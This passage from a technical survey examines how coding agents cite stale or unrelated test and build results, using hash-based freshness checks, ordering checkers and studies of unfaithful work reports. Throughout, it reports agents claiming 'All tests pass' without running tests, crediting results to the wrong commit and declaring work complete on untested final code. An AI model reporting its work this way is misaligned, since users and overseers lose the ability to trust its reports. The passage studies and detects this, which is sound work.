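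This would add about one kilobyte to the message for each later record, so Ghosh would limit how long after an event an agent can cite it. In theory, the repair would catch all ten stale messages in the benchmark, because the log contains the event that made each claim stale.

It doesn't work on the invented run. The agent cites the passing tests from step 12 and attaches every later record, including the edit to config.py at step 15, the deletion of debug.log at step 17 and the clean linter run at step 18. The claim is still proven. The suite never ran again, so no later failure is on record, and the rule about undisclosed commands doesn't apply because the deletion and the linter both succeeded.

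The receiver can now see the record of the edit that broke the build, but the rule for test claims checks only for another run of the suite. The repair therefore catches an agent that reran the tests and hid a failure, but not one that never reran them. In one respect this creates the wrong incentive, because an agent that reruns its tests after every edit risks losing a proof it would have kept by stopping after the first pass.

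Changing the test command could cause a similar failure. PCM currently treats two test commands as the same only if they match exactly. If the repair kept that definition, an agent's tests could pass with `pytest` and later fail with `pytest -x`, and its claim would still count as proven. This could happen without any dishonesty, since a programmer might well add `-x`, which stops the run at the first failure, while looking for a bug.

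Complete records would also help check a claim like "I never edited the tests", which is hard to check when a missing entry could hide an edit. PCM can't express such a claim, but an unbroken chain from the first record to the last would rule out missing entries. The sender would still have to reveal which file each edit changed, and the chain would not include edits made by other processes.

### When nobody ran the tests again

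No rule that reads only these records could have found the broken build. Zhao proves a more general result. If two histories have identical records, but a claim is true in one and false in the other, a rule that reads only the records must return the same verdict for both. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong for one of the histories, so a rule that never makes a false ruling must return "undetermined".

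The invented run fits this pattern. In one history, nothing else uses the setting's old name, so the rename at step 15 is harmless. In the other, a file that the agent never opened still uses the old name, and the build breaks. The agent's actions and their results are the same in both, so unless somebody runs the tests, the only safe verdict on the claim that they still pass is "undetermined".

A receiver can reach that verdict by treating later changes as a reason for doubt. Ghosh recommends two such checks that would work with PCM as it stands. The receiver can refuse evidence whose oldest record is above a certain age, but that probably wouldn't help here, because an agent can get from step 12 to step 20 in a minute or two. The receiver can also refuse evidence older than the last change it knows about. This would work if the second agent knew when the code last changed, for example from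 the time of the last commit.

Ghosh's other proposed repair ties the claim to the code that the executor tested. The agent would name a version in git, which records versions of a project's files. The executor would copy that version into a new folder that the agent can't write to, run the suite there, and log the version's identifier. The receiver would compare that identifier with the identifier of the code it is about to merge and, as with Xueping Gao's digest check, would not rely on the result from step 12. *Assay* (2026) builds a system on this idea.

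*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tests a stricter rule on agents that configure network routers. Its system, EvidenceNet, keeps a counter that goes up with every successful configuration command. EvidenceNet accepts an observation only if the system made it after the most recent command. The researchers broke a working network nine times and each time submitted the observations from before the fault. A check of the observations' contents alone accepted all nine submissions, and EvidenceNet accepted none.

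The table compares these rules, as their designers describe them, in three situations where the suite passed at first and the agent then cites that pass. The last row applies EvidenceNet's rule to files.

| | Code changed, suite failed on a rerun | config.py changed, no rerun | Only debug.log deleted, no rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the delivered program pass? | No | No | Yes |
| PCM as it stands | Proven | Proven | Proven |
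| Every later record attached | Failed | Proven | Proven |
| Exact code version named | Refused | Refused | Refused if git tracks debug.log |
| Any later change makes evidence stale | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The last column shows the drawback of the strictest rule: it requires a new run even after the deletion of a log file, which doesn't affect the tests. Rerunning a suite that takes a few seconds is quicker than deciding whether the deletion was harmless, but a suite that takes hours may keep the receiver waiting longer than is acceptable.

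The little evidence available suggests that a language model given all the later records may fail to recognize when a change matters. Zhang and colleagues prepared 24 sets of network observations, each with one planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a reading that a later reading contradicted. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24, even when the material they received included the contradicting reading. A simple program with a rule for each type of defect rejected all 24, but the researchers had written it knowing what the defects were. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so a better one might do well.

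Zhang and colleagues suggest a middle course that amounts to still-valid matching. In the invented run, changing config.py would make the test result stale, but deleting debug.log would not. The system would also have to track indirect effects. Where the dependencies are uncertain, they would fall back on treating every change as a reason to check again.

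## Tying a claim to the version of the code it covers: Assay

Still-valid matching needs a list of the things each claim depends on. For claims about code, part of that list already exists, because a source file usually has to name the other files it uses in import statements. *Assay* describes a tool that reads these statements. When an agent runs a check, the tool logs the claim with a hash of the checked files and everything they import. If the hash later changes, the claim is stale. This comparison would probably have caught the stale test results that PCM accepted, because the program had changed in each case.

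### From files to hashes

The short code is a hash, also called a digest. A hash function takes data of any length and returns a string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for SHA-256, a common one. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a hash that looks unrelated. Two inputs could in principle share a hash, but for a good function nobody knows how to find such a pair. A program can therefore check whether a file has changed by comparing hashes, without keeping the old file. It can't recover the old file from the hash, so a matcher that needs to inspect an earlier state has to rebuild it.

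*Assay* groups a project's files into modules, which are directories in the current version. To get the content hash h(m) of a module m, the tool hashes each file, sorts the list of file names and hashes, and hashes that list.

Module a depends on module b if some file in a imports some file in b. The dependency cone of m, written cone(m), contains m itself, the modules it imports, the modules those import, and so on. The tool computes one hash for the whole cone:

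ĥ(m) = H(h(m), ĥ(d₁), …, ĥ(dₖ))

Here H is the hash function and d₁ to dₖ are the modules that m imports directly. Their cone hashes already cover everything they import, directly or indirectly, so the tool computes each hash once and reuses it. If several modules import each other in a circle, computing the formula would never finish, so the tool treats the circle as one unit and gives its members the same cone hash.

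Each log entry records the claim ("tests pass"), the modules it covers, and each module's cone hash when the check ran. The tool adds the command, its exit code, a hash of the output, and the number of tests if it can recognize that number. It also logs failed checks, so the two failures at step 5 of the invented run would stay on record.

A claim logged at step t is fresh at a later step u if ĥₜ(s) = ĥᵤ(s) for every module s the claim covers. Otherwise it is stale.

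### Why the hash changes when it should

Two propositions justify this rule. Let Δ be the set of modules whose content hash differs between steps t and u.

The first is soundness, which means that a claim is stale if any module in the cone has changed. In symbols, if coneₜ(s) ∩ Δ ≠ ∅ for some s, where Δ is the set of changed modules, then ĥₜ(s) ≠ ĥᵤ(s). A changed file changes its module's content hash. That hash is an input to the module's cone hash, which is an input to the cone hash of every module that imports it, and so on up to s.

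The second is minimality, which means that if nothing in the cone has changed, the claim is fresh. In symbols, if coneₜ(s) ∩ Δ = ∅ for every s, then ĥₜ(s) = ĥᵤ(s) for every s. Import statements are part of the files, so unchanged files still import the same modules. The cone therefore has the same members with the same contents, so its hash is the same.

The argument for minimality has a small gap. Adding a file can change which file an existing import statement refers to, which makes the claim stale even though nothing in its old cone changed. This errs on the safe side, and a rerun is probably a good idea anyway.

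An agent can therefore find out before an edit which claims it will lose. These are the claims about the edited module and every module that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

### The invented run, with and without an import

Suppose the agent claims at step 12 that parser.py passes its own tests, and suppose these tests can run without building the rest of the program. In this example, each file is a module, and a toy hash function replaces the real one to keep the numbers small. It multiplies a module's content hash by 31, adds the cone hashes of any modules that module imports, and keeps the last three digits. It would be useless in practice because anyone could find two inputs with the same result. The content hashes below are invented.

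| | Step 12 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash of parser.py | 41 | 41 |
| Content hash of config.py | 27 | 63 |
| Cone hash of config.py | 31 × 27 = 837 | 31 × 63 = 1953 → 953 |
| Cone hash of parser.py, if it imports config.py | 31 × 41 + 837 = 2108 → 108 | 31 × 41 + 953 = 2224 → 224 |
| Cone hash of parser.py, if it does not | 31 × 41 = 1271 → 271 | 271 |

If parser.py imports config.py, its cone hash changes from 108 to 224 and the claim is stale from step 15. If it doesn't, the hash stays at 271 and the result from step 12 still supports the claim at step 20. Deleting debug.log at step 17 doesn't change the hash in either case, since nothing imports a log file.

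"The build passes" is about the whole program, so it is stale from step 15 with or without the import.

If the agent had undone the rename at step 16, the cone hash would have returned to 108, and the claim would have been fresh again without a new test run. A rule that counts later changes, like EvidenceNet's, would still have rejected the claim.

With directories as modules, the tool would treat parser.py and config.py as one module if they were in the same directory. The rename would then make the claim about the parser stale, even if neither file used the other.

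### Three bindings on five repositories

The researchers compared the cone hash with two simpler choices, a hash of the whole repository and a hash of the module alone. They took five open-source web frameworks and gave each module one claim. Then they drew 100 random sets of four modules, treated each set as edited, and counted the claims each method would recheck.

| Repository | Modules | Dependency cone: rechecked | Whole repository: rechecked | Module alone: rechecked | Module alone: needed rechecks missed |
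|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 100% | 2.1% | 22.7% |
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 100% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 100% | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 100% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 100% | 57.1% | 29.3% |

How much the cone saves on a project depends on how its modules depend on one another. FastAPI consists mostly of small examples that depend on one central package, so a random edit usually affects a single module. In Axum, almost everything else depends on a few modules, and four random edits will often change one of them.

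The last column probably understates how much hashing the module alone misses. Its figures fit the rest of the table only if they are averages of the share missed in each trial. If the trials are pooled instead, the module hash missed about 73% of the rechecks needed in FastAPI, where 7.9% of claims needed a recheck on average and the hash triggered 2.1%. In Axum it missed about 93%. The pooled shares are higher because a few edits account for most of the stale claims. For instance, editing FastAPI's central package affects 177 of the 195 modules, and a module hash would flag only one of them.

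The experiment shows how much rechecking each method requires, but it can't show that the cone is right. A recheck counted as "needed" if the import graph implied it, so the cone hash had to score perfectly. Nobody ran any tests after the edits to see which results had changed.

### Accepting only the current version

A team can avoid working out dependencies by discarding all evidence whenever the code changes. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design company MewDesign does this with five coding agents that plan, write, review, release and reconcile changes. Each evidence record names a claim, a version and a result. The agents may close a task only if every required claim has a passing record for the latest commit, which is a saved version of the code.

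In one episode, a commit passed its tests in a running test environment, and then a review led to a new commit. The approval and evidence for the first commit lapsed at once. About an hour later, the reviewing agent found that the automatic checks still referred to an earlier state of the code, and it stopped instead of reusing them. This is a single case from one company, reported by its employees, and Pang and colleagues don't estimate how often the rule fails.

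The rule amounts to hashing the whole repository, so it has the 100% recheck rate in the table, but it can't miss a dependency inside the repository. That seems worthwhile just before a release, when a team would want to rerun everything anyway. The rule suits an agent's closing report less well, because every earlier check the report cites would need to be rerun after the last edit. It also works only if the version covers all the edits. If an agent tests, edits and reports without committing, the commit stays the same, so a matcher would need a hash of the working files.

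This rule requires only one passing record per claim. If a test passes once and fails once on the same commit, the pass satisfies the formula, much as one success was enough for PCM. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which there must also be no record for the same claim that shows a failure or an error.

### Keeping a stale claim on record

Stale evidence can be kept even after it is refused, since a reader may want to know why an earlier result no longer counts toward the final state.

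*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) proposes a format for such records. The log is append-only, so a program can add entries but never change or remove them. Each claim is a separate entry that links to the evidence and, where possible, to the exact value it relies on. A checker's verdict is another entry. If a later check contradicts the claim, the program adds a new verdict and keeps the old one.

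A reviewer could then search the log instead of reading it. One of the proposed searches lists every claim in the final report that failed verification or whose evidence is missing or stale. In the invented run, it should return "the build passes", with a link to the build at step 12. But the format has no rule for deciding when evidence is stale, so it would need something like a cone hash. Yin and colleagues have not tested whether such logs help reviewers.

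### Dependencies that the imports don't show

The soundness proposition covers only the dependencies that the tool finds. For most languages, *Assay* finds imports by searching for text patterns, and it can miss modules that a program chooses while running or code that another program generates. If parser.py looked up its settings by name at run time, its cone hash in the example would stay at 271 and the stale claim would pass as fresh. *EA-Graph* points out that a missed dependency gives no signal, so from outside the failure looks like correct operation.

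Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, measured a very similar failure. The study followed 441 review comments through invented histories of small Python programs, in which later edits sometimes brought a fixed problem back. A tracker recorded which functions ran during each check and repeated the check only when one of them changed. It missed all 13 cases in which a changed configuration constant had brought the problem back, because the functions were the same as before. When the tracker also recorded the constants that the code read, it made the same decision in all 6,420 comparisons as a policy that repeated every check at every version, with 34% fewer test runs.

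Observing what a check uses while it runs can therefore find dependencies that a search for imports misses, but only in the parts of the program that the check happened to run. *EA-Graph* suggests building the list of dependencies in two independent ways, from the source code and from what the agent consulted during the check, and comparing the results. In one of its experimental sessions, an agent did this unprompted and found a shared helper that no earlier session had recorded.

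Another gap is that a claim tied only to parser.py stays fresh even if someone rewrites every test. The parser doesn't import its tests, so they are outside its cone. The claim can also name the test directory to close this gap. As a rough safeguard against deleted tests, the tool's merge gate, which controls whether a change is merged, blocks the change if fewer tests ran than before, unless a person has approved it.

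### State outside the repository

A test result can also depend on things outside the repository, such as the compiler, a database or a remote server. Koch would attach to each piece of evidence a list of what could invalidate it, including tools, datasets, AI models, hardware and policies. A new compiler, for example, would invalidate an old build result but not a person's approval of the requirements. If the list might be incomplete, a checker has to recheck more, because a change could have gone unnoticed.

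*A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) gives a more exact condition for reusing a result. The system must have recorded every dependency, and each check must read only recorded inputs that can't change in place. Updating a model or pointing a name at different data can break this condition without changing any file. The paper's fallback is a counter for the whole system, like EvidenceNet's, which is safe but again requires rechecking everything.

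So in the invented run, matching hashes at steps 12 and 20 would support "the tests still pass" only if the tests used nothing outside the repository, or if someone had checked that anything they did use outside it was also unchanged.

### Stale does not mean false

A changed hash means the old evidence no longer covers the code, but the claim may still be true. If the agent had only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment in config.py, every cone hash above that file would have changed, but every test would still have passed. A matcher should therefore return "undetermined" for a state claim whose only evidence is stale, and "contradicted" only after a new check fails.

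How often a claim marked stale is still true depends largely on how finely the system tracks changes. In the generated projects used to test *EA-Graph*, an update made about 17 of 96 program behaviors differ from their reference. Tracking whole files flagged about 88 of the 96, so roughly four in five warnings were false alarms. In Alenezi's study, tracking whole files triggered a recheck after 58.5% of unrelated edits, compared with 5.0% for tracking functions and constants. *Assay* tracks whole directories, which is coarser than tracking files.

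Finer tracking also takes time. Alenezi's method was 3.3 times slower than repeating every check when the tests ran in millionths of a second. It would save time once a test took more than about 0.4 milliseconds, as most real tests do.

Sometimes no rerun is possible. *EA-Graph* calls a claim "unprovable" if something the claim depends on has changed and the new version isn't available. It keeps this verdict separate from the decision about what to do with the code, so that an agent doesn't delete a working function just because it can no longer prove the function correct.

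### What happens with language models

*Assay* tested its merge gate on twelve scripted situations, without a language model. The gate admitted the three honest ones and blocked the nine dishonest ones, including one that cited a test run from before the edit. The same people designed the tricks and the defenses, so the results show that the gate works as intended, but not that it would stop a capable agent looking for a way around it.

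In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) tested how models react to stale results. They gave models a correct function along with a failure report from an earlier, faulty version, presented as if it were current. Qwen2.5-14B broke the function in 34 of 135 runs, compared with 4 of 135 when the report was current. In one task, the fix had changed a cipher's letter shift from 12 to 4. When given the old report, a smaller model changed it back to 12 in all five runs.

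Neutral text of the same length also led the 14B model to break 17 functions, so part of the damage may come from the longer prompt. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. But the result shows that stale reports of failed tests can do harm, as can stale reports of passed ones. In the invented run, the report of two failed tests at step 5 is stale after the edit at step 8, and an agent that read it again at step 13 might undo its own repair.

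Gao and colleagues also tested a set of safeguards that tied evidence to the current code, ran extra tests before accepting a change, and kept the last version that had passed. With the smaller model, the number of correct functions broken fell from 13 to 0 of 135, but the number of faulty ones repaired also fell, from 100 to 93. In a later experiment on 24 bugs from real projects, they varied the version check separately and found no clear effect, but the agents finished so few tasks that a modest effect would have been hard to see.

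### What a matching version does not settle

If the test doesn't cover the claim, the claim can be false even when the hashes match, nothing outside the repository has changed, and the test passed.

In Alenezi's study, when the only check was the example given in the review comment, the system reported 37% of the unfixed problems as fixed. Repeating that check at every version didn't help, but using five checks per comment lowered the figure to 2.6%.

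Xueping Gao found the same problem in repairs by coding agents, even though each passing result carried the digest of the final source code. One example is the Django patch that flushed output on every write and so passed a test meant for the explicit flush command. In another, a model fixed the sorting of records by primary key, the field that identifies each record, and the final code passed both requested test suites. But the model had also deleted a line that sorted records through related tables, and neither suite tested that. An existing test elsewhere in the project caught the error.

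Whether a claim holds can also depend on the state of the running program. Gao checked whether a version of the compression library zstd could decode an empty file without requesting more memory. The library requested four bytes the first time and none after a warm-up. The code was the same both times, so a hash of it couldn't distinguish the two results, and a test that passed after the warm-up would not support a claim about first use.

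Requirements can change while the code stays the same. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) describes a version of Pong that passed all 21 of its tests but failed a new requirement that at least half of the ball's speed be horizontal. The measured value was 0.481. The test results were current, but none of the tests had measured the ball's direction.

A model that reads current evidence may also claim more than it supports. Gao gave two models stored test records and asked for a verdict, the facts behind it and how far it applied. All 122 verdicts that came back were correct. But 16 of the responses misreported the facts, and another 11 claimed more than the test had covered.

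## Reports that credit evidence to the wrong version: SWE-chat and AgentSWE

The stale results in the last two sections came mostly from experiments designed to produce them. Learning how often agents make this mistake in ordinary work requires reading the reports they write for real users. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this with sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding-agent logs. Developers contribute by installing a tool that records their sessions in public repositories. By September 2026, the collection held 11.6 million events from more than 700 repositories.

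### How the disputed claims were coded

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 annotations that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had classified as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept only cases in which a user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. They merged repetitions of a claim only if they were about the same state, so "the build passes" said before and after an edit would count as two claims.

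For each claim, the researchers noted what the agent had asserted and how the record differed. They sorted the differences into eleven subtypes in four categories. Two of them coded the claims independently, with an average kappa of 0.757 across the subtypes, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They could code 339 of the 395 claims.

| Category | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|
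| Overstating what the work achieved | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreporting an observation | 45 | 13.3% |
| Giving a faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| Crediting evidence to the wrong source, object or state | 28 | 8.3% |

The numbers add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to two categories. Of the 28 claims in the last row, 3 name the wrong source, 13 the wrong object and 12 the wrong state. Those 12 claims, 3.5% of the total, are the version errors, in which the agent credited one version with real work or a real result from another.

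The count of 12 may be too low. The coders put a claim in this subtype only if the evidence identified both mismatched states. If an agent ran its tests, broke the code and then said that everything worked, they might have filed the claim under overstated success instead. Another subtype, with 13 claims, covers wrong statements about whether or when an action happened, and some of those may also be timing errors.

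### Two real results, credited to the wrong version

In one session, the agent pushed a fix for a release workflow and told the user that the fix was "already on that PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge one branch of a project into another. Merging includes only the commits that are on the branch at that moment. This pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the fix was on the branch but not in the merged code.

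An any-step matcher would find the push and accept the claim. A final-state matcher would accept the claim if it checked the branch and reject it only if it checked the merged code. The decisive evidence is the times of the merge and the fix.

In another session, the agent pushed a fix and then reported that production, the live service, was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

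This error resembles using the build at step 12 of the invented run as evidence for the program at step 20. The pull request error is the reverse, because the agent credited new work to an older version. Comparing commits, much as *Assay* compares hashes, would have caught both errors. The healthy result included its commit, so the agent only needed to compare that commit with the one it had just pushed.

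Whether an error belongs to this subtype depends partly on how the agent words its report. In a third session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The coders filed this under overstated completeness because the agent reported the work as done when the changes had not reached the pull request. If the agent had written that the merge was "on the pull request", they might have treated it as an attribution error.

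### When a later check counts against an earlier claim

Yang and colleagues often learned from events after the report that a claim was wrong. They counted a later check as evidence only if it concerned the same target, under the same conditions and in the same state, allowing for any changes in between.

In one case, an agent changing a database reported "All tasks complete" after two tests had passed. The task required new, rebuilt and recovered tables to have the same indexes, which speed up searches. For some existing tables in a certain form, the code stopped before adding the indexes. The agent discovered this when it reread the source after the report but before repairing it. The code was still the version the report had described, so the rereading counted as evidence. If the agent had reread the code after a repair, it would have seen a different version.

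Suppose the user in the invented run tries to build the program an hour after step 20 and the build fails. If nothing has changed since the report, the failure contradicts "the build passes". It does not contradict the claim that the build succeeded at step 12, because config.py changed at step 15. If a colleague edited the code during that hour, or the user built with a different compiler, the failure alone does not show whether either claim was true.

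The researchers left 56 of the 395 claims (14%) unresolved because the records did not establish the relevant state, and they couldn't restore the original environments from the transcripts. When records are incomplete, coders probably miss version errors more often than other kinds, because they have to identify two states to find a version error. If none of the 56 were version errors, the 12 known ones would make up 3.0% of all 395 claims. If all of them were, the share would be 17.2%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows that the 3.5% figure is very uncertain.

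### How common unfaithful claims are, and how well a detector finds them

To estimate how often reports contain errors, which a collection of disputed claims can't show, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random. They took one report from each where they could and kept the 435 that described work. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the record up to that point, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it went beyond what the record established. A missing test alone was not enough.

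Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim of any kind, and 100 contained two or more. The researchers present these figures as describing their sample, not as an estimate for all of *SWE-chat*, partly because they took only one report per session, which made reports from sessions with many reports less likely to be selected.

They also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to split a report into checkable claims and compare each with the earlier trajectory. It uses the eleven subtypes as a guide to what to look for. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The table shows the results on 2,356 claims. Macro-F1 averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, each of which combines precision and recall.

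| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

FaithDetector is sometimes too strict about evidence. In one report, the agent said that an installation command had generated package-lock.json. The record showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked at the file afterward, but the annotators accepted the file's creation as a normal effect of the command.

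Yang and colleagues do not break down the prevalence figure or the detector's scores by subtype, so neither isolates timing errors. A rough calculation from the scores implies that 484 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful and that FaithDetector missed 63 of these. If version errors made up 3.5% of the 484, as they did among the disputed claims, there would be about 17, and FaithDetector could have missed them all and still achieved the same scores.

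### Linking a claim to the first entry that names a file

Researchers who match claims to logs automatically need a rule for choosing which log entry each claim refers to. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used 5,851 *SWE-chat* sessions to measure how much of an agent's work its final message mentions. They linked each claim to at most one action in the log. If the claim named a file or command, their program chose the first log entry whose target contained that name. Rules like this produced 45.2% of the verdicts, and a language model, which they call the adjudicator, produced 52.8%.

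Choosing the first entry matters when an agent changes a file repeatedly. Suppose the agent in the invented run had edited parser.py three times, setting a line limit of 100 at step 8, 200 at step 10 and 150 at step 14.

| Claim | Edit that settles it | Edit chosen by the first-match rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I first set the limit in parser.py to 100" | Step 8 | Step 8 |
| "I then raised the limit in parser.py to 200" | Step 10 | Step 8 |
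| "The limit in parser.py is now 150" | Step 14 | Step 8 |
| "The limit in parser.py is now 200" (false) | Step 14 | Step 8 |

The rule matches only on the file's name, so it links all four claims to step 8, including the false one. Choosing the last entry instead would get the third and fourth claims right and the first two wrong. A rule that always picks the same position in the log can't account for words like "first", "then" or "now".

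The table also favors the rule by assuming that the first matching entry is an edit. Agents usually read a file before they change it. Under the rule as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe it, a read of parser.py at step 2 would match first and support none of these claims.

A denial such as "I did not modify the config" counts as supported if no log entry touches the file. If reading a file counts as touching it, the rule would reject a true denial from an agent that read the file without modifying it.

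The choice of entry does little harm to what the researchers wanted to measure. They found that the average report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. If a report described three edits to one file, the rule would count only one action as mentioned, so the true share may be a little higher. But the median report made four claims and the median session had 59 actions. With those numbers, even a perfect matcher linking each claim to one action could not raise the share above 7%. Using the rule to decide whether claims are true would be much riskier.

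The adjudicator had a different problem. Without seeing its verdicts, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged.

| | Adjudicator: supported | Adjudicator: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The adjudicator and the human coder agreed on 55 claims, for a kappa of only 0.185. The human coder rejected 37 of the 66 claims that the adjudicator credited, while the adjudicator rejected only 7 that the coder accepted. In one claim that failed the hand check, an agent wrote "All tests pass" although it had only searched through test files during the session and never run a test.

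The matching process found 35.3% of all the claims unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report this figure but draw no conclusion from it, which seems right given the hand check. They regard it as a lower bound because the adjudicator was lenient.

Better agreement with the human coder would still not have shown that the adjudicator could choose the right step. The coder had to decide whether an action in the log supported the claim, which is what an any-step matcher checks. Both the coder and the adjudicator could accept a passing test that ran before the last edit.

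### Code that never ran in its final form

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the harder job of building other agents. In the ten "Creation" tasks, the coding agent starts with an empty folder and a written requirement, such as a request for a program that repairs bugs. It can test its work on two sample cases. When it stops, the benchmark freezes the folder and treats the contents as the delivery, so any edit made after the last test run is delivered untested.

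Five models attempted each task once, and 42 of the 50 runs ended with a report. Wang and colleagues compared these reports with the agents' actions, the delivered files and the feedback the agents had received. AI systems proposed the labels and the researchers reviewed them. They counted a report as unsupported only if the record contradicted it, and six reports met this criterion. Four of the six said that code worked or had passed a check, but the code, or the part the claim covered, never ran in its final form.

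GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one of these four reports. It said that the final version of its bug-repair program produced the required output for both sample cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. The last edits may have done no harm. The delivered program scored 27.7 out of 100 on cases the agent had not seen, the second-best result of the five models on that task. But the agent lacked evidence about the file it delivered, and the report would have been correct if it had said that "an earlier version" produced the output.

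In the other two unsupported reports, the agents contradicted feedback or checks they had already seen. In all six, the agents said the work was complete. The record did not contradict any of the 19 Creation reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure.

In the benchmark's "Optimization" tasks, the coding agent improves an existing agent over several rounds, and the benchmark delivers the version that scored highest on the sample cases, even if it is not the latest. In one run by GPT-5.5, the third round scored 40 and the later rounds scored 20 and 30, so the benchmark delivered the third. GPT-5.5's final report described features it had added to one file in round four, including a safer way of writing output, but in the delivered version that file was identical to the original.

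A matcher that compared this report with the last state of the agent's workspace would probably have accepted those features as real, while one that inspected the delivery would have rejected them. In the invented run, the user receives the program as the last action left it. When a selection or deployment step comes between the last action and the delivery, a matcher has to compare claims about the delivery with the version the user received.

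### How often the conditions for stale reports arise

The four unsupported reports are about one in ten of the 42, but the sample is small and the tasks are unusual. Other studies measure how often agents leave their last edits unchecked and how often later edits break working code.

Agents commonly change code without checking it afterward. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real coding sessions and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 17.1% to 35.7%. Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after making edits, 186 of them (57.8%) without a check between the edit and the mark. Many of the unchecked edits may have been fine.

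Edits that break working code are rarer. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) ran agents on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made from real software issues. They saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each distinct version. Among runs that reached a correct fix, 1–8% ended with the fix broken, depending on the model and the set of tasks. In another 3–31%, a later edit broke the fix but the agent repaired it before stopping.

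So "the bug is fixed" would have been true partway through and false at the end in up to 8% of those runs. Cim and colleagues did not examine what the agents reported. The agents never saw the hidden tests, so they may have had no passing result to cite for the correct version.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting the reporting error itself. Its agents could end a run by declaring the work verified. The study counted a declaration as supported only if a relevant check had run on the delivered code after the last change to the source. In 149 runs with no planted obstacles, 14 failed this test. In a second set of 149, run with slightly different software around the model, 13 failed, which is about 9% in each set. These figures combine agents that relied on an outdated check with agents that had never run a relevant one. They also cover only one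 model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and rest on a single AI assistant's review of the records.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports a much lower figure, finding that 1.7% of agents' pull requests had descriptions highly inconsistent with the code. Comparing descriptions with code can reveal that a claimed change is missing from the final version, but not that a test result came from an earlier one, because the code doesn't record when it was tested.

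### Errors that nobody noticed

All 339 coded claims come from cases in which a user objected and the agent conceded. Tang and colleagues, whose annotations supplied the cases, could see a problem only if a developer complained about it in the conversation. They point out that developers silently work around some problems, which hides some kinds of error more than others. *SWE-chat* may also be missing sessions whose work the developer abandoned, because those sessions may leave no log.

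Version errors may be especially easy to miss. In both sessions described above, a user who looked for evidence would have found a real push in one and a real healthy result in the other. To notice the problem, the user had to compare times or commits, or find that the fix wasn't working. In the invented run, a user who builds the program will see the break at once. If the rename had broken only a rarely used feature, the user might not notice for months, and by then might not connect the failure with the agent's report.

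Version errors could instead be overrepresented among the claims that users challenge, because users may be more likely to notice a failed deployment than a slightly wrong explanation of a bug.

The random sample of 435 reports largely avoids this problem, because the annotators read each report whether or not a user had objected. Sorting the sample's unfaithful claims into the same eleven subtypes would give a first estimate of how common version errors are, including those that users did not notice.

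## Checking the order of events within a run: ToolSandbox, Gaia2 and AgentLTL

Choosing the first log entry that mentions a file goes wrong because it ignores what came before and after that entry. ToolSandbox, Gaia2 and AgentLTL each include a checker that accounts for order. All three grade what an agent does, for example whether it turned on cellular service before trying to send a text. None of them checks whether a sentence in a report is true. But "the tests passed after the last edit" is also a statement about order, so a matcher could use much of their approach.

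### ToolSandbox: required and forbidden events

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark from Apple with 1,032 tasks in simulated phone apps. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, scored 73 out of 100. The models are long out of date, but the scoring method is still useful. Each task's author lists milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not happen.

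In one task, the user asks the agent to send a text while cellular service is off. The milestones are:

1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent looks up the recipient.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the text, after milestone 3.

The agent may complete the first two in either order. An ordering that leaves some pairs free like this is a partial order.

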